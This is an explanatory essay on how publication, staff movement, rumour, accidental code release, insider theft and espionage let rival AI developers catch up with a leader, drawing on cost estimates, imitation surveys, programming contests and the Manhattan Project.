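# Catch-up research: how far copying limits a leading AI developer's lead

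## What a technical lead is and why copying might limit it

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has a technical lead when its best systems can do things that its rivals' systems cannot yet do. Rivals respond with catch-up research, which reproduces a capability or technique that someone else has already shown to be possible. In one well-known case, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a language model called o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Researchers had speculated for years that extra computation while answering would bring new abilities, but OpenAI said little about how it had made the idea work. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of the same kind.

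Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, count this as the most significant example of what they call leaky knowledge. They argue that OpenAI could help its rivals without publishing its method, because the release alone showed that the approach would scale, and other companies could then shift their effort to a target they knew was real. The release dates alone can't prove this, since DeepSeek may have been well into its own work on reasoning when o1 came out. The dates also don't show OpenAI's true lead, because the time between two releases equals that lead only if both companies waited equally long before releasing.

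How far such copying goes matters for more than market share. The White House's AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). If followers reliably copy whatever the leader finds, perhaps nobody gets that far ahead.

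### What a follower can copy

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is one that is behind it. Both need compute, data and algorithmic insights. Compute is the computing capacity that a developer uses to train, test and run its models. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Training uses all three to produce model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model.

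A model's weights are stored in a file. A thief who copies the file has a working model at once without paying to train it, though he still needs compute to run it. The theft gives him only one model, but he can adapt it or train another model on its outputs (a practice called distillation), and a skilled team can infer part of the design from the file. The file does not contain the training code or the record of failed experiments, and when the leader releases something better, the thief has to steal again.

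A stolen insight doesn't give the thief a model immediately, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, if a technique halved the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a follower that learned it would get twice as much out of the same chips in each later training run. It could also combine the technique with its own researchers' discoveries.

Insights are also harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer generally cannot isolate an insight in a single file, as it can with model weights. Parts of the insight are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some insights. An insight is valuable because it is compact and widely applicable, and these qualities also make it easy to pass on. RAND warns in the full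 report that unauthorised spread could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish.

People disagree about how much of a lead consists of insights and how much of compute. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, the coming algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He made this forecast while arguing for much tighter security at American AI companies. If he was roughly right, a follower that obtains the leader's insights can close most of the gap, but if compute matters more, it could know everything the leader knows and still lag.

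### Three measures of a lead

Two people can disagree about the size of a developer's lead because they are measuring different things. Suppose the leader now scores 120 points on a test of AI systems and the follower scores 100, a score the leader passed eight months ago. One person could say the lead is 20 points, and the other could say it is eight months.

- The *lead in time* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Here it is eight months.
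- The *capability gap* is the difference between them at the same moment, which is 20 points.
- The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The leader took eight months over those 20 points. Say that the follower, with proven techniques to copy, can gain 5 points a month: its catch-up time is four months.

L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and the follower's scores at time t. The lead in time is the value of d for which L(t − d) = F(t), and the capability gap is L(t) − F(t). The catch-up time is the value of c for which F(t + c) = L(t), assuming the leader makes no further progress after t.

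Of these measures, catch-up time depends most directly on how easy copying is. Observers almost never see it, because leaders keep advancing. Release dates, such as those of o1 and R1, give only a rough estimate of a different measure, the lead in time.

The choice of measure matters most when the pace of research changes. The leader in the example gained 2.5 points a month. If research sped up and the leader gained 10 points a month for at least eight months, a follower still eight months behind would be 80 points behind instead of 20. A follower still 20 points behind would be only two months behind. Someone who reports that "the lead hasn't changed" could mean either case.

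### The argument that copying limits a lead

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from leader to follower by any channel, lawful or not. Many people hold that diffusion will stop anyone from getting far ahead in AI. Kokotajlo (2019) reports having heard versions of this view several times and argues against it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo summarises the view as the claim that growth will be continuous and involve many projects, that trade and theft will spread innovations, and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. The argument needs five premises.

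1. Copying a technique costs less than discovering it. The discoverer pays for the failed attempts as well as the one that worked, while a follower knows that an answer exists and often roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows the others that they can do it too, and they pour effort into reproducing it.

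2. The knowledge that followers need gets out. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Where nobody publishes, researchers still gossip and change employers, outsiders reconstruct methods from public information, and states can spy.

3. Rivals have the means to use what they learn. Besides compute and data they need people with tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies fail this condition. In stealth aircraft, and in extreme ultraviolet lithography (a process for printing the finest features on computer chips), the leaders have stayed ahead for decades, because their advantage rests on industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge.

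4. Diffusion therefore keeps the lead bounded, even as research speeds up. The further the leader moves ahead, the larger the stock of proven techniques that followers have yet to copy, and so the faster they can advance. Arbel and Tokson go further: in their view a leader that accelerates often pulls its competitors along with it.

5. A bounded lead is too small to be decisive. A follower a few months behind still has its armed forces and its industry, and several followers can combine. Sotala gives a reason for doubt here. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might suffice.

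The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. For example, easy copying doesn't help a follower that has no chips, and a follower with plenty of chips can't copy a method the leader keeps secret. The conclusion is only that the lead never grows large enough to end the contest. It doesn't require any follower to overtake the leader.

A lead can be bounded in time without being bounded in capability. Copying might keep a follower eight months behind, year after year, while faster research turned those eight months into a wider and wider capability gap, as it did in the example. It is the capability gap that bears on whether one side could overpower the other. So a defender of the argument has to show either that the lead in time shrinks as research speeds up or that the larger capability gap is harmless.

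### The opposing argument: a leader that hoards

A leader can keep its methods and best models private while reading everything its rivals publish. Its private discoveries then improve its own AI. Under automated AI research, where AI systems carry out most of the research, better AI produces the next discoveries sooner. These stay private too, so the leader's advantage compounds.

In Kokotajlo's small model, such a leader pulls away from the runner-up even though the other projects together innovate more than it does. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if AI brings no sudden jump, only something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He called his case an argument by historical analogy and said he was not very confident in it.

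The two sides disagree about how fast the leader would make discoveries and how fast those discoveries would get out. Kokotajlo expected the rate of discovery to rise enormously but the rate of leaks to rise only a little, because people, companies and governments would still be much the same. He admitted that AI might make spying easier or harder, and wanted someone to study the question properly. Arbel and Tokson instead dispute the claim that the leader's progress would compound. They write that diminishing returns are the norm in technology and that the final bottlenecks will probably be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. They think rivals would catch up soon after the rivals' systems entered the same cycle of self-improvement, unless that cycle produced truly exponential growth.

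A company that keeps its best models to itself also forgoes the income from selling them, so it needs investors, a parent company or a government willing to wait for a return. Kokotajlo thought it quite possible for a company to do this for five years, and pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which at the time had never made a profit.

### The dispute from 2008 to 2014

Both arguments are older than large language models. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a sudden runaway improvement.

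Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs have fallen so far that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributed this to useful tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

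A few days later he listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. One was "info leaks." The more competitors can learn about one another's efforts, the more they copy the best, and the smaller the differences between them become. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily. His point about leaks already contained much of the later argument for diffusion.

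Yudkowsky expected the opposite, a "fast, local increase in capability". He pictured an AI that rewrites its own code and so gets better at rewriting it. AI programs at the time had such different designs that none could use what another had learned, so he inferred that an AI's improvements, and the further gains that compounded from them, would probably stay local. He added that even if AIs did share improvements, this would not rescue humans, because a biological brain could adopt almost none of them. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

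People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right about sharing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, counts this point against him because engineers now routinely build what one neural network has learned into another. One reader objected that separately trained language models have no easy way to merge what they know, and another noted that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything.

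This obstacle may matter less for copying between companies than either side of that debate implies. Yudkowsky granted that abstract insights would pass more easily between minds that could do AI theory themselves, though he thought AI systems would reach that stage late. Human engineers have always been able to do AI theory, so DeepSeek's staff could write whatever they learned from o1 into their own code, even if the two models' weights were incompatible.

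In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the front-runner's lead would survive the transition to machines far more capable than people, and argued that a fast transition favours a single winner. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which opened an online discussion of his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Katja Grace observed that until a project's AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

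## Why copying a known technique costs less than finding it

The argument that copying limits a lead depends on a follower being able to reproduce a technique with fewer resources than the leader used to find it. The follower saves mainly by skipping the search, and a small example gives a sense of how large that saving can be.

Suppose there are 100 candidate techniques for making a model reason better, in 20 families of five, and exactly one technique works. Every test takes the same amount of work, and a failed test rules out only the candidate tested. A developer that tests them in random order is equally likely to find the working one on any of the 100 tests, so it needs (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5 tests on average. A rival that knows the right family has five candidates to try and needs (1 + 5)/2 = 3 tests on average. A rival that has the recipe needs one test, plus any debugging required to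 get its own version working.

A rival that knows only that one of the 100 candidates works still needs 50.5 tests on average to find it. But unlike the leader, it doesn't risk searching when none of them works. Say the leader began with a 50% chance that one of the 100 would work. If none did, it would run all 100 tests without success. Over many such projects, it would average 75.25 tests each and succeed in half of them, or 150.5 tests per success. A rival that takes on only problems someone else has already solved averages 50.5 tests per success.

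If q is the chance that an answer exists, the leader needs an average of 50.5 + 100(1 − q)/q tests per success, or 950.5 when q is 10%. So the news that a technique exists helps most when people doubted the idea and little when everyone already expected it to work.

The news also helps a rival keep going. Suppose a leader starts with even odds that one of 100 candidates works. After 80 failures, it should put the chance that one of the last 20 works at one in six, and it might reasonably give up. A rival that knows there is an answer can be sure it is among those 20. This may help explain the "four minute mile" effect.

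### Four grades of knowledge

A follower may know a little or a lot about what the leader has found. In the example, the follower's costs differ greatly across four levels of knowledge.

| Grade | What the follower has | Tests it expects to run |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Evidence that something works, such as a rival's new product | 50.5, with no risk of searching for nothing |
| Direction | A good idea of which family of methods to try | 3 |
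| Recipe | The method in enough detail to rebuild it | 1, plus debugging |
| Working implementation | Code that already runs | None, apart from checking that it runs on the follower's own machines |

A rival that knows only that the technique exists saves 47.5 tests by learning the direction, and only two more by learning the recipe. A leader that guards every detail but reveals which family it used therefore spares its rival most of the search. This result depends on the families being small. With five families of 20, a rival that knew the family would still expect to run 10.5 tests.

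The cost of debugging is harder to estimate. It depends on how complete the recipe is and how much tacit knowledge the follower has. Each attempt may also need a large training run, in which case the single test in the third row could cost more than dozens of small early tests.

Real cases rarely fit one grade exactly. The release of o1 showed rivals that the technique worked and gave them some direction, but no recipe. Google's transformer paper gave everyone a recipe.

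### How much AI developers spend on the search

Copying can save a lot only if the search for techniques uses a large share of a developer's research compute. If nearly all of that compute went into final training runs, which produce the models a developer releases, a follower that already knew the leader's techniques would still need almost as much compute as the leader used.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

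The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added the training and research figures together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The documents date from September 2024, so part of that year's spending was still a projection.

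Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each model's final run. It assumed that GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of every range gives about $130 million, and the high end gives about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

One company in one year might be unusual, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. The last column below is calculated from the paper's percentages.

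| Developer and period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If a follower could skip everything except the final training runs, it could match OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of the compute bill. The likely saving is smaller, because some of the other 90% wasn't spent searching for techniques.

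 A follower needs synthetic data too, and much of the research was for models that OpenAI had not yet built.

The two followers in the table also spent money on R&D beyond their final training runs. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier should learn what works from the leaders, run fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's split is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its final-run total is an estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2%, but this is an understatement because the R&D total still includes the research behind them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The ratios also don't distinguish money Z.ai spent rediscovering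 what OpenAI knew from money it spent on its own ideas.

These are all shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Newer figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, don't separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more of that went on training, research and internal use.

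The same distinction matters for the best-known claim about cheap catch-up. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek gave a training cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covers the chip-hours for the official training run at an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, its total R&D compute bill would be about $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek's real share could easily lie outside the range of those three companies.

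A low training cost for a later model does not prove that its developer copied a particular rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so any developer that trains later pays less for the same performance.

### What imitation has cost in other industries

Economists have measured imitation costs more directly in industries other than AI. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first such study in 1981, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data on 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so those figures come from actual experience. For the other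 14, the innovating company estimated what imitation would take.

On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half the products, and for about one in seven the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. These more expensive imitations were not better products. In many of these cases, the innovator had long experience with related products, and rivals could not get that know-how from a patent.

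These savings are much smaller than those in the search example. One reason is that Mansfield and his colleagues counted every cost of bringing a product to market, including factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. An imitator has to pay for these however much it knows. In AI, a follower likewise has to pay for its own final training run. Suppose it spends as much on final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, which was 9.6% of OpenAI's total R&D compute spending. If it also had to repeat about 61% of OpenAI's other R&D compute, it would spend 65% as much as OpenAI, which matches Mansfield's average. If it had to repeat only a tenth, it would spend under 19% as much. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on how much exploratory work a follower must redo, which can't be determined from the spending figures.

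Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) covered far more industries in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked 650 American R&D managers in 130 lines of business what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's R&D cost. Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* reports a 1988 survey that asked 358 Swiss firms similar questions. The table gives the middle answer from each survey. The American figures are for products, and the Swiss ones combine products and processes.

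| Kind of innovation | Cost in the US survey | Cost in the Swiss survey | Time in the Swiss survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% | About 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% | About 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% | About 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% | About 10 months |

The unpatented rows are the closer comparison for a technique that an AI developer keeps secret instead of patenting. They suggest that a follower saves between a quarter and three quarters of the cost, and that breakthroughs, which matter most for a lead, are harder to copy than routine improvements.

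Copying some innovations saves little or no money. In 26 of 127 American lines of business, the typical answer was that duplicating a major patented process would cost more than the original R&D. In another 10, it was that nobody could duplicate one in time to matter. For major unpatented products, which are more like a secret AI technique, the corresponding counts were seven and four.

Part of the explanation may be that copying often means redoing the research. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate ways of learning about a rival's new products from 1 to 7. The managers rated independent R&D highest, at 5.0, compared with 4.8 for reverse engineering and 4.1 for hiring the rival's researchers. Of the four grades, many of these companies seem to have had existence or direction and had to work out the recipe themselves.

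Both surveys record managers' opinions, and the American one probably missed many small start-ups because it covered only companies with publicly traded securities. Managers within the same American industry also disagreed so much about costs that differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level. The finding that imitation is usually cheaper is better supported than any particular percentage, since both surveys and Mansfield's study of actual products found it.

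### What happened when contestants could see the best solution

A series of programming contests comes closer than surveys can to isolating the effect of seeing someone else's solution. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 19 contests in which people submitted 45,914 programs for NP-hard problems. No known method quickly finds the best answer to such problems in every large case, so contestants can keep improving on one another's programs.

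In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading programs from the start. The organisers later kept programs hidden for the first two days and then disclosed them. This made it possible to compare the hidden phase with the same interval in fully open contests, and with the open phase of the same contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records (programs that beat all earlier ones) as hidden phases.

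Yin and Wang explain the difference with a simple model. A solution has many components, each with its own score. A contestant either starts afresh, drawing new scores for every component, or takes the best solution so far and works on one component until it improves. If everyone starts afresh, the number of records after n attempts grows like ln n, the natural logarithm of n. If some people refine the best solution, it grows much faster, like n/ln n. Hiding the best solution stops most contestants from refining it, though they can still refine their own.

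The result is good evidence that access to working solutions speeds up progress, but the organisers did not assign openness at random. In the hybrid contests, the open phase always came second. Easy improvements should have been scarcer by then, but contestants may also have worked harder as the end approached. A record could be a tiny adjustment to someone else's program, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean 2.3 times as much improvement.

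The contests also tested only the highest grade of knowledge, since contestants in an open phase got a working implementation. An AI company usually gets far less from a rival. Contestants could also test a change with few resources against a single agreed score. An AI developer may need thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works at full scale, and it has no single score that captures everything it wants. Disclosure helped every contestant, including the leader, so the faster pace doesn't show how much disclosure narrowed the leader's advantage.

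Yin and Wang also examined data-science contests in which solutions stayed hidden, and there the record holder did have an advantage. Record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far. In the model, the record holder's rate falls only as 1/ln n, so the ratio of the two rates would grow almost sevenfold between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt. Yin and Wang suggest that closed AI development is similar, because the company with the best model can refine it while its rivals must surpass a model they can't inspect. This supports Kokotajlo's picture of a leader that keeps its discoveries secret, provided that rivals learn as little as the contestants did.

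### What a copier misses

A follower that receives a recipe avoids the leader's failures but does not learn what the leader learned from them. Suppose the leader next looks for a second technique, again one of 100 candidates in 20 families, and its earlier failures have ruled out ten of the families. The leader now expects to run 25.5 tests, while a follower that copied only the first technique expects to run 50.5.

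The size of that disadvantage depends on how much can be learned from a failure. Denrell and Fang point out in *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress* that success is more informative than failure when there are many wrong options and only one right one. In the search example, one failed test still leaves 99 candidates, while a successful test identifies the right one. But a leader may have accumulated hundreds of failures, and even a failed AI experiment yields measurements that can hint at what to try next. The know-how that made some of the products Mansfield studied so expensive to imitate probably came partly from such experience.

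A follower that has to redo some of the research recovers part of this loss. One manager who helped Levin and colleagues test their questionnaire said working out what a competitor had done could also help a company's own research in other areas. A follower that copies in the cheapest way may therefore be less prepared for the next problem than one that spends more on copying.

There is also a limit to how far a follower can get by copying alone. In Denrell and Fang's model, each company makes 100 separate choices, with ten options for each and only one right. Companies improve only by copying the best performer, one choice at a time, and they can't tell which of its choices are right. Suppose the leader has 40 choices right and a follower has 10. Each choice the follower copies raises its expected number of right choices by 0.3, but if it copies all 100, it ends with exactly 40, the same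 as the leader.

The follower also loses some correct choices when it copies. By chance, it would have had about six right among the 60 that the leader has wrong, and it overwrites them with the leader's mistakes. If it could recognise those six and keep them, it would reach 46 correct choices and overtake the leader. So a follower can pass the leader by combining what it copies with what it has found itself, but it needs a way to judge which is better. AI developers can test their choices, which the companies in the model never do, so they are less likely to copy blindly.

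Denrell and Fang also find that in the model, an industry makes more progress when its companies start out roughly level, because the lead then changes hands and everyone copies a variety of leaders. When one company starts far ahead, the others mostly copy that company and lose the useful practices it lacked.

This is consistent with the argument that copying limits a lead, which only requires followers to stay close, not to overtake. But a follower that makes no discoveries of its own can't start copying a technique until it learns something about it. It therefore stays behind on each new technique for at least the time it takes for that knowledge to get out and for the follower to build a working version.

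## How techniques leak from inside a company, and what security can prevent

How soon a follower can start copying a technique depends on how the knowledge gets out. The follower may learn from a rumour only that the technique exists, while an engineer it hires from the developer can bring the whole method.

### Publication and job changes

Followers learn the most for the least effort from published research. They can reproduce a technique from a detailed paper, and if the code is released too, they have a working implementation. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI developers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances.

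When several developers hold the same secret, it lasts only until one of them publishes it. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. He adds that outsiders can learn many aspects of how developers train from models with openly released weights, though the developers of these models still withhold some details, such as the mix of training data.

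People who change employer can bring a recipe, along with the tacit knowledge and memory of failed experiments that a recipe leaves out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary. Companies may also recruit people for this knowledge. Aschenbrenner says he heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on a Google paper about its Gemini models to offer them senior jobs.

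The law does little to stop this. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains that under American trade-secret law, a company has to show that a rival got the information by improper means, and it loses protection if it didn't take reasonable steps to keep the secret. Working out a secret from a product that anyone can buy is lawful.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran into these limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees took confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. According to Dagens' *Court throws out Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI*, she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI around the same time, but had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI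 induced them to steal anything or that they used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

xAI then focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who it said had disclosed secrets in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li denies wrongdoing. Lin dismissed the case for good in June, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She held that asking a candidate about past work does not amount to inducing him to reveal secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. The case is evidence that staff move between rivals in groups. It isn't evidence that any technique moved with them.

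### Conversation and rumour

People can give away an insight in conversation without noticing. Intelligence officers use elicitation, which means steering an innocent-seeming chat towards what they want to know. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work openly, at conferences and over dinner. Information also often leaks without elicitation. Shlegeris says researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets, and that he often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

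A rival usually learns from a rumour only that a technique exists, and the rumour may be wrong. In November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q*, which Shlegeris treats as the beginning of o1. A rival couldn't tell from those reports whether the project worked. In the search example, raising the chance that an idea works from 10% to 50% reduces the number of tests per success from 950.5 to 150.5. So even a rumour that is right only half the time can save a follower many tests on an idea that most people doubted.

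A leading developer can also misjudge how much has leaked. Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping its work on reasoning models quiet, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about the method.

### Accidental release

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software with a Claude model. The update included a debugging file from which anyone could rebuild the tool's 1,906 files of source code. Anthropic had made the same mistake in February 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the 512,000 lines of code across GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and thousands of developers were studying them. Anthropic blamed human error, not a security flaw, according to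 The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find*.

This gave rivals a working implementation of the software around the model, but not the model weights. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight does cover such software, because the software can make a trained model more capable. For example, readers learned that Claude Code handles long sessions by keeping a small index loaded at all times and fetching details from separate files when it needs them. A rival could try that design with its own model the same day. The code also included references to unreleased features, such as an agent that runs in the background, which showed rivals what Anthropic was working on.

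### Theft by an insider

An employee can steal recipes and working code together. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs.

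At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages covering Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files were therefore mainly about building and running the machines that train AI, and less about what to train on them.

Ding founded a company in China in 2023. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of the company's documents referred to Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Whoever wrote that evidently thought that knowing how to build the platform was most of the work of building it. Ding's convictions establish that he stole the files, but they don't show that anyone built what the files describe.

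In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

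### What Soviet spies gained from the Manhattan Project

A state's intelligence service can bribe or threaten employees, get its own people hired, break into networks and plant microphones. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this case because a hidden microphone is nearly useless for stealing a huge file of model weights but may be enough to steal an idea.

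How much of this happens at AI companies is unknown. The investor Marc Andreessen has said he assumes that China downloads all American AI research and code every night.

The Manhattan Project is much better documented, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gathers historians' findings about it. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. If Holloway is right, spying cut the Soviet lag from six or seven years to four.

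The Soviet Union also got a lot of help without spying. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. According to another historian, Michael Gordin, the Soviets used it as a general guide to methods of separating isotopes (a way of producing bomb material), a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of engineers. Its omissions also hinted at some approaches that probably wouldn't work. In the terms used for AI techniques, the report gave the Soviets direction.

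The American government had reasons to publish. Some officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about such an important matter, and some thought the Soviets would soon learn most of it anyway. A single official account also made clear what tens of thousands of former employees could and couldn't discuss.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, guarded the most technical secrets but was willing to release the general outline. His critics thought the outline would save a rival more time than the technical details would, and Gordin judges that they were "more right than wrong." Their view fits the search example, where learning the direction saved far more than learning the recipe.

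The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including data on isotope separation and designs for a plant. Two of them independently handed over the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviets copied that design for their first test. Having two sources reassured them that it wasn't American disinformation.

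The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage. The Western allies had bought up the world's best uranium ore. The poorer ore that was left would have made a simpler uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build, but the Soviets could use that ore to produce plutonium. An AI developer that is short of chips might likewise use a stolen technique to get by with fewer.

The size of the saving is disputed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes Holloway's dates as apparently a subjective guess, but one that deserves some deference because he studied the Soviet programme so thoroughly. Holloway himself thought the spying would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war. Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the spying saved the Soviets any time, because they checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, though they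 "surely saved much uncertainty." Two or three years seems more plausible than none, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

Even by Holloway's estimate, a very successful spy ring cut the lag by less than half. He also credits the strength of Soviet physics, without which the stolen material would have been much less useful.

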